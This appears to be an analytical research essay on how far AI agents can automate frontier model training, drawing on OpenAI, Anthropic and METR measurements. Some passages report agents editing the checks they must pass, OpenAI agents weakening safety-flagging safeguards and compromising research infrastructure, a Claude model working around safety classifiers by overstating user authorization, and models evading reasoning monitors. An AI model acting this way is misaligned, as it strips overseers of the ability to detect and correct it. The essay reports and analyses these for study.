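OpenAI grouped these tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need; nobody timed people doing them. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent review the sessions and classify each task as a success or a failure, using only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The November figures come from an updated method, so they can't simply be added to the September graph.

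Leaving out unclear outcomes can make a large difference to the success rate. Suppose 100 sessions have clear outcomes, half of them successes, and another 50 have unclear outcomes. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 33% to 67%. Training work probably produces many unclear cases, since a mistake like BLOOM's can go unnoticed for days.

The choice of tasks also changed during the year. If monitoring runs and writing inference code were the only tasks, and monitoring grew from a fifth of them to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the models got no better at either. OpenAI warns that its figures don't separate such shifts from gains in ability.

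The shift may also have lowered the agents' success rate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated at more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. People who see an agent succeed tend to give it something harder next time, and that lowers its success rate. So the doubling from 23% to 46% could overstate or understate the improvement.

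"Unaided" covers only the time between the request and the result. A researcher first chose a task that seemed suitable for an agent and wrote the instructions, and somebody later had to decide whether to use the result. An agent that needed one correction doesn't count as an unaided success, even if it saved the researcher most of a day. In the six months before the September report, a person corrected, redirected or took over from the agent at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that were still true in October, the 35% unaided success rate would imply that over 70% of such tasks succeeded, with or without help. The real figure is probably lower, because agents should need fewer interventions as they improve.

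OpenAI's figures also have no human baseline. A researcher given the same request might need to ask a colleague for help, which would count as a failure by this standard.

### Where agents have replaced a colleague

Researchers at OpenAI used to bring broken experiments to office hours held by several infrastructure teams. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The company can't tell from this how often the agents' answers were right, but researchers whose experiments still didn't work would presumably have gone back to asking people.

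This evidence is behavioural and doesn't depend on a classifier. It fits the 79% figure for monitoring and the cases at Amazon and Anthropic in which agents traced training failures to their causes. But planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

Agents now do a lot of work in parallel. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Running time is a poor measure of quality, and the people OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount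 for three months of access to the best agents. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful if its failures are quick to spot and the task is easy to retry.

### Anthropic's sessions

Anthropic reports a much higher success rate for Claude. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude's two-hour diagnosis of the crashing training jobs was one of these sessions.

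Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. A judge from the same family may accept a plausible but wrong answer for the same reason that the agent gave it. Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over the year, which gives the trend some support.

The 76% is compatible with OpenAI's 35%, because an open-ended problem isn't necessarily a long one and the two companies use different judges and tasks. A later Anthropic measure, which weights tasks by how long they would take a person, gives a lower figure. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad prompt, with people supervising. These ratings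 also came partly from Claude.

Some of Claude's best results are in areas where agents do badly on average. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which customers' programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The work was similar to the serving tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time. But Anthropic chose to write about a success, so the result may not be typical. Claude could also use the error count to check whether each fix was working.

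Claude also had a clear score in the nearest thing to a complete research project that Anthropic has described. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. The score was the share of that gap which a method recovered:

share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

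If the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80, for example, a result of 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, and recovered 97%. They used 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

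### Speeding up a training program

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, but doesn't say how much faster the same person could make the code in a month.

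METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test in which agents achieved gains of between 1% and 2%. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two. In METR's results from July 2026, the agents started from the 78th record, a time of 85.56 seconds set in March.

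METR wanted to know when it pays to use an agent instead of a person. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find the easy gains cheaply and then run out of ideas, so an agent is the better buy below the horizon and a person above it. If A(x) is the agent's improvement in percent after spending x dollars, and people need h dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the amount x* at which

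A(x*) = x*/h

To estimate h, METR asked two of the contest's most active contributors about six of their records. They had spent around 140 hours on changes that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model used the code and discussions to estimate the effort behind all the records. After METR scaled these estimates up to match what the contributors remembered, they came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

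Each agent had five days and up to $10,000 to spend on running the model and on 32 GPUs for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, while two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had none. Opus 4.8's final version ran about 1.5% faster than the starting point, saving 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5's ran about 1% faster. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

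The agents' own measurements had shown larger gains. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest will also keep some changes that only got lucky timings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Even if none of them had any effect, the fastest of 650 single timings would typically beat the average by about three standard deviations. When METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

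The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes that had survived. About 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes the maintainer considered worth accepting. One rejected change switched off part of the learning once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which is useful for winning this contest but little else. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loading, a bottleneck the agent had found by studying step times in its own training logs, as a human engineer might. Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought would be less useful for other models.

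The horizon depends heavily on what human work costs. At $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. At $10,000, it would be $14,400, more than the agent's whole budget. METR's figure of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the thinking behind the records. One contributor estimated that this thinking took about 500 hours for 18 records, or nearly 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours contributors reported for an average record. Including that thinking time would make the agents look considerably better.

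Spending a second $10,000 does not add another 1.5%, either. Agents seem to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a new run is likely to find many of the same ones. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments accounted for 70–90% of most runs' costs, but it doubts a cheaper setup would have raised the final speedup much.

The difference between 52-fold and 1.5% probably comes mostly from the starting point. Anthropic's program had plenty of inefficiencies to remove, whereas dozens of people had already spent two years removing them from NanoGPT. A leading developer's main training code is more like NanoGPT. But it can become inefficient again when the hardware changes, as Solar Open's engineers found while getting training to work on new chips. Agents should be most valuable then.

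Both companies have released stronger models since July. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how fast models are improving, though in this pilot people worked alongside the AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. METR put the wider effect on the pace of research at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, also with people and AI working together.

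### Long tasks and matters of judgment

METR has people and models attempt the same tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours two years later. METR could only establish that Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, because it had too few tasks long enough to measure it.

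In November METR updated its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that can't be checked automatically. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where software could check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. They did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

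Designing a test and running one are very different jobs for a model. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to a perfect score fifteen months later. A developer could therefore let models run evaluations well before it could let them decide what to evaluate.

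The results from METR and OpenAI seem to conflict. A model from the spring of 2026 succeeded half the time on METR's 16-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents in October succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's.

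Part of this gap comes from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index of benchmarks into METR's task lengths. Another part comes from OpenAI's strict definition of success, which counts a task as a failure if the model needs a single correction. But a good part of the gap is probably real. A benchmark task comes with everything the model needs, while a colleague's request often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which of Azure's network devices carries training data.

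Epoch AI found a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own staff's everyday work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its own index of benchmarks.

Both kinds of measurement are relevant to a training run. An agent can check its fix for a compiler error by recompiling, so METR's horizons may be a fair guide to how well it will handle such errors. Deciding whether a small jump in the loss deserves attention is more like the work at Epoch AI.

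### Five steps in a row

A training run needs many pieces of work to go right, and success rates multiply. If an agent has a 79% chance of completing each of five steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all five is

0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31

If one of the five steps has a 25% chance of success instead of 79%, the chance of completing all five falls to about 10%. To complete all five 90% of the time, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 98% of the time. The 79% is OpenAI's rate for monitoring runs, and other steps will have different rates, so this only illustrates how fast the chances shrink.

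Real steps aren't independent either. An agent that understands the codebase will tend to do well at all five, so the true success rate for the whole chain is probably above 31%, though it can't exceed the 79% rate for any one step.

The calculation also assumes that the agent gets one attempt at each step and carries on regardless. In practice it can check its work and try again. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a check detects a failed one. With a single retry, the chance of getting a step right becomes

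p + (1 − p) × d × p

and with as many retries as it takes to pass the check, it becomes

p / (1 − d(1 − p))

The table gives the chance of getting all five steps right when p is 79%, assuming that the check never rejects good work.

| Share of failures the check detects | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| A third | 43% | 44% |
| Half | 51% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 88% |
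| All | 80% | 100% |

The agent will eventually succeed if the check detects every failure. If it detects only a third, unlimited retries are hardly better than one retry, because most of the bad work passes the check. More than half of the finished chains would then contain an undetected error. A third is a plausible figure for a fairly good check. When Anthropic had Claude review its past code changes, the review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

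An agent's success rate at a step matters less than whether its failures are visible. A crash, a failed compilation or a drop in speed is obvious, so an agent can keep trying until the problem is gone. An agent that caused a silent bug like BLOOM's would have no reason to try again, though checks like TrainCheck's can expose some of these errors.

Retrying also helps only if a new attempt could succeed where the last one failed. An agent that failed because it lacked information will probably fail again for the same reason, as METR's agents did when they ran out of new ideas for NanoGPT. In that case, trying another model or giving the agent more access may help more than further retries.

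Cost also limits how many times a developer can retry. An agent can reread a log in minutes, but SmolLM3's developers had to repeat a trillion tokens of training. If an error appears only at the end of a long run, a developer can afford one retry or perhaps none.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the check, and Amazon's debugging agent could not. An agent that can edit the test it has to pass can bring d down to zero without improving its work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

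### The evidence for each step

The table matches these results to the steps of a training run. A dash means that no result applies to that step. People chose the task in every case, and most of the tests come from the companies that make the models.

| Step | Best evidence of unaided work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose to train a model | — | |
| Obtain and connect chips | — | |
| Prepare data | Claude Opus 4.7 chose fine-tuning examples slightly better than published methods did (Kang and colleagues) | Training on all the examples still gave a better model |
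| Test the recipe at small scale | Speedups of about 52-fold on a small training program (Anthropic) and 1.5% on NanoGPT (METR) | The goal was a single number, fixed in advance |
| Launch pretraining | — | |
| Watch and repair | 79% success at monitoring runs (OpenAI); a crash across tens of thousands of jobs diagnosed in two hours (Anthropic) | Undetected faults may count as successes |
| Run the later stages, including RL | 25% success at inference and serving code (OpenAI); 97% of the gap recovered in a study of model supervision (Anthropic) | Neither result covers a complete stage of a large model's training |
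| Evaluate | Near-perfect scores at reproducing published results (Anthropic); no useful new tests designed (Newsroom America) | Reproducing a result is much easier to check than designing a test |
| Continue, stop or release | — | |

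## Which decisions still rest with people, and why?

Nobody has published a success rate for agents at deciding whether to train a model or what to do with the result. People may make these decisions because they have knowledge the models lack, such as which gains from small tests tend to vanish in larger runs. Or the company may have reserved the decisions for people, even if the models have the same knowledge. Better models and records could replace the human knowledge, but people will keep making the reserved decisions unless those with the authority choose to give it up.

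In its September 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that its staff still choose what to research and which findings deserve follow-up, and that they also decide when to expand a system, halt it or release it. Judging an idea mostly takes knowledge, while pausing a run also takes the authority to leave expensive chips idle.

### What experienced staff know

Few people who have led frontier training runs have described how they made their decisions. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, comes fairly close to doing so. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the company. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several years earlier, steady gains from scale in multiple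 projects had led OpenAI to seek far more computing than it had planned. Both decisions relied on early evidence and turned out well, so they don't show how often OpenAI's researchers trust a small result that later fails.

Some decisions follow rules that a script can apply. Reflection, for example, accepted a change to Beam's recipe only if the gain held up across its ladder of small models. But that test covers only what the developers measure. According to Pachocki, current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so a recipe may look better on benchmarks than it is in use. Someone also has to choose which abilities to pursue. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research, but has prioritized automating AI research and work on alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards).

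During a run, the question is often whether to stop or wait. Suppose the loss jumps slightly. Engineers can stop and investigate, which takes r hours whether or not anything is wrong. Or they can let the run continue for t hours and see. If p is the chance of a real fault, waiting costs pt hours of wasted training on average, plus the investigation they then have to do anyway. Stopping at once is cheaper if

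p > r/(t + r)

If an investigation takes two hours and the alternative is to wait 24 hours, engineers should stop the run when they think the chance of a real fault is above 8%. If the investigation takes 12 hours, the threshold is 33%. A script can calculate the threshold, but somebody has to estimate the chance of a fault. An experienced engineer does this by remembering similar jumps in earlier runs, or a change that a colleague made the day before. On a cluster of Beam's size, 24 hours of training on a damaged model would waste about 147,000 GPU-hours.

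Engineers never write down some of what they remember. Reflection's engineers logged each failure and its fix, but such a log probably contains much less about the alarms they ignored or the settings they tried briefly and dropped. Knowing what not to try is probably part of why OpenAI's engineers thought a handful of people could retrain GPT-4.

### Anthropic's 129 wrong turns

Anthropic has tested how well its models decide what to try next in a research investigation. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had pursued an idea that led the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the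 model or the researcher had the better idea.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, and it didn't select the model's bad decisions in the same way. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview usually makes better decisions than a researcher.

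Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the models' suggestions came out ahead only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough estimate for ordinary work. If a share s of a researcher's decisions are wrong turns and the rest are strong, the model's suggestion should win

0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

of the time. If one decision in ten is a wrong turn, that comes to 24%. The model would win half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns. This is crude, because the 20% covers several models and many decisions are neither strong nor bad. It may also undersell the models, since one that suggests the same strong move as the researcher presumably doesn't count as better.

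The judging also has a weakness, because the judge knew where the researcher's idea had led, but nobody tried the model's idea, which might have failed in a different way. The comparison between models is more useful than either percentage because all the models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic treats the rise as an early sign that models are getting better at such decisions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still placed a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that.

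### Could agents learn it from records?

Models have already acquired some expertise that once took people years to build up. Willison (2026) transcribed part of an Anthropic video for investors in which co-founder Tom Brown describes getting Claude to run on AMD's chips. Supporting a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. Mythos did it in three days with almost no human help, and adapted or wrote nearly all the kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had reason to pick a flattering example, and running a model on new chips is easier than training one on thousands of them. Still, Solar Open's engineers had needed a lot of experience for similar work on the B200. Unlike an agent watching a loss curve, Mythos had working code for three other chip families to draw on and could check whether each kernel's output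 was correct.

Companies can also give agents their old logs, code changes and chat messages, and an agent can read far more of these than a new employee could. The records are probably improving, because researchers who work through agents have to type out instructions and corrections that they might once have kept to themselves or mentioned to a colleague. One Anthropic employee recalled that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans", such as help with a script. When Claude helps instead, the exchange is saved in a transcript, and Anthropic built its 129-moment test from transcripts of this kind.

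A shortage of full-scale runs is harder to fix. A developer can run thousands of small experiments, but it trains few models at full size. Suppose an agent has a rule for deciding which recipes to scale up, and the rule has been right in all of the last n runs. With 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% after ten runs and 6% after fifty. By the fiftieth run, the chips and methods will have changed so much that the first few may be poor guides.

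By the same arithmetic, a researcher whose judgment was right in five large runs may have been lucky. People may learn more than models do from a few examples, but the 129 moments don't test that. The shortage of runs is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who is very sure about such decisions, but only a weak reason to expect people to stay ahead of models.

Smaller decisions give an agent many more cases to learn from. Beam's pretraining alone had 103 recoveries. Developers could also create practice cases by deliberately causing faults in small runs, as was done to test SCOUT and SDCHunter. But small runs would teach an agent little about faults that appear only at full size, such as the Korean cluster's slow data loading.

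Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An agent with mediocre judgment could then make up for it by trying more ideas, which works when an experiment takes an hour on one node but not when a decision commits a whole cluster for a month.

Human expertise could also decline. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Engineers who hand every routine fault to an agent will have less experience when an unusual one occurs.

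### Who can stop a run

OpenAI used its authority over training several times in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran containers for training (isolated software environments in which a model can, for example, run commands). It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and computing for RL fell sharply while teams adapted. The two-week pause in RL came in the same period. Until August 6, most of the computing for RL experiments with Astra, its newest class of models, went to testing the new safety and security measures.

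On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further, this time because early tests suggested that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. Researchers could now use it only in more secure environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. That rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

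In the week after the new restrictions, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class RL fell by another 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for most of those GPUs, and the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the RL workloads that OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

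The company was deciding how far to trust its agents, so an agent could not have taken over these decisions just by knowing more than the staff. Any advice it gave would have been open to the same doubts. Anthropic has seen milder problems with Mythos 5.1, which occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but that could still mean up to a hundred in a million responses.

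People can use their authority only if they notice that something is wrong. Pachocki reports that OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the models' written reasoning, and that this is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can better control what they write and can do more without writing anything. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence people have in their monitoring.

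A run that looks healthy normally continues until someone stops it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes reversing this default for RL by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run. OpenAI is still working out the details. Agents could draft much of that documentation, but someone would have to decide whether it was good enough.

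### Will people keep the authority?

OpenAI's leaders want people to stay in charge even if models no longer need their help. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", wrote Pachocki and the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a passage quoted by The Decoder. They said such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. At the end of November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

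These are statements of intent, which a company can change. OpenAI also wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says the system would work under human supervision. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, yet Pachocki also hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the reasoning circular. A developer that thinks its rivals are delegating more may start to see each human approval as an unacceptable delay.

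People could also keep the formal right to decide but lack the time to use it well. An OpenAI researcher with 5.7 agent workdays to review each day could spend about 84 minutes on each, even if they did nothing else for eight hours. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude helps produce so much more code. Someone who approves whatever arrives is still responsible for the decision but contributes very little judgment. The danger is smaller for rare decisions, such as whether to release a model, than for the hundreds of small ones that precede them.

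### Anthropic's limits on other developers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also limited how much the model would help people outside the company with frontier AI development, including pretraining pipelines, distributed training and AI chip design. At first, users could not see these limits. According to the system card that Willison quotes, the model would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

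Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, though unsure how serious the risk was. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was worried about competitors, especially in China. It may have had both concerns, and its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

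Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the leading lab really wanted to slow progress, it should stop using the model for that work and let everyone else have it, and then the frontier would not advance. That is true only until someone else uses the model to overtake the leader. His complaint about the imbalance of power is harder to answer, because Anthropic decides both who gets full help and whether it needs to follow the same rule.

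The secrecy also meant that a team debugging a training run could not have told whether a bad suggestion from Claude was an ordinary mistake or the result of a hidden limit. Anthropic backed down a day after the release. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that API users would get a reason.

The limits themselves still applied to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in October, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. This help page describes them as covering a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. It predates the newest model, Fable 5.2, which came out in November, so it doesn't show whether that model has the same limits.

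Anthropic's checks can interrupt an agent that a developer has left to look after a training run unattended. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent could trigger them by opening the wrong piece of training code. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then normally continues with a weaker model. Through the API, the request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback, so an agent could halt in the middle of a repair that the model was able to finish.

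## Do these limits slow AI progress?

People still sign for the chips, decide what counts as success and approve the release. How much this matters depends on whether one is forecasting AI speeding up research teams that still include people or AI training its own successor with nobody involved. Suppose people spend one day approving a six-month project and AI does everything else. That day makes the project less than 1% longer, but the company still hasn't automated the project end to end.

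AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, and anyone who watches only for complete automation can miss this change. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

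speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-week project might have eight weeks of coding and small tests, which agents can do, and two weeks of decisions that people make, so p = 0.8. If agents do the coding and tests ten times as fast, that part takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the agents worked instantly, the two weeks of decisions would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5. In the tenfold case, decisions grow from 20% of the project's time to 71%, and the staff may feel that they are holding everything up although the work is moving much faster.

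That ceiling assumes that the two weeks of decisions stay fixed. A company can reassign the people who used to write code, and if they cut the decision time in half, the project takes 1.8 weeks and the speed-up is 5.6. Reassigning people works for code review, which many people can share, but not for a decision that only one executive can make. A company can also skip steps. If agents can build and test all four candidate designs in a day, nobody needs to spend a week arguing about which one to build.

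The work left to humans can also grow, as code review has at Anthropic. If the two weeks of human work in the example became four, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to about 2.1.

Machine time can also limit progress. Beam's pretraining and main RL stage together took about 50 days. If a developer needed 180 days to produce such a model and all the other work became instantaneous, it would finish 3.6 times as fast. Agents could shorten these two stages by making the training code more efficient. The developer could also prepare the next model while the current one is training, so new models would come out more often even though each took as long as before.

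### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to an unusual amount of internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

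METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of around two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

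When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, and 1.4 may then be closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Tuning can raise scores without a matching gain in ability, so in that case the 1.9 based on Anthropic's own trend might be the better guide.

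The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. This matters for forecasts because a faster trend may continue, but a single jump is little help in predicting the following year.

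METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It did not estimate how much AI had accelerated each stage of training.

People still did essential work during all of this. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So a company can roughly double its pace even when it is not close to running a whole training project without people.

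*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that hardware faults, scarce data and human approvals are not about to stop the acceleration. But METR's finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

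METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

A small difference in such estimates can have practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, where AI is a plausible cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, but the uncertainty is too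 large to distinguish that from 2.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

### Can more research labour replace more experiments?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

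A model's abilities depend on the compute used to train it and on how well the software uses that compute. If software and compute had each contributed half of past progress, and compute kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, since the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

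Better software in turn requires labour to think of ideas and write code, and compute to test them. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour when compute for experiments is fixed. Doubling or tripling software progress then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate, but METR warned in its May review that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

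The dispute over compute turns on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today's level. A common formula for the pace of software progress, Y, is

Y = (aLʳ + (1 − a)Kʳ)^(1/r), with σ = 1/(1 − r)

Here, a is the weight given to labour. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), the type of model Cotra uses. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements. Unless compute grows too, extra labour adds less and less, and progress has a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

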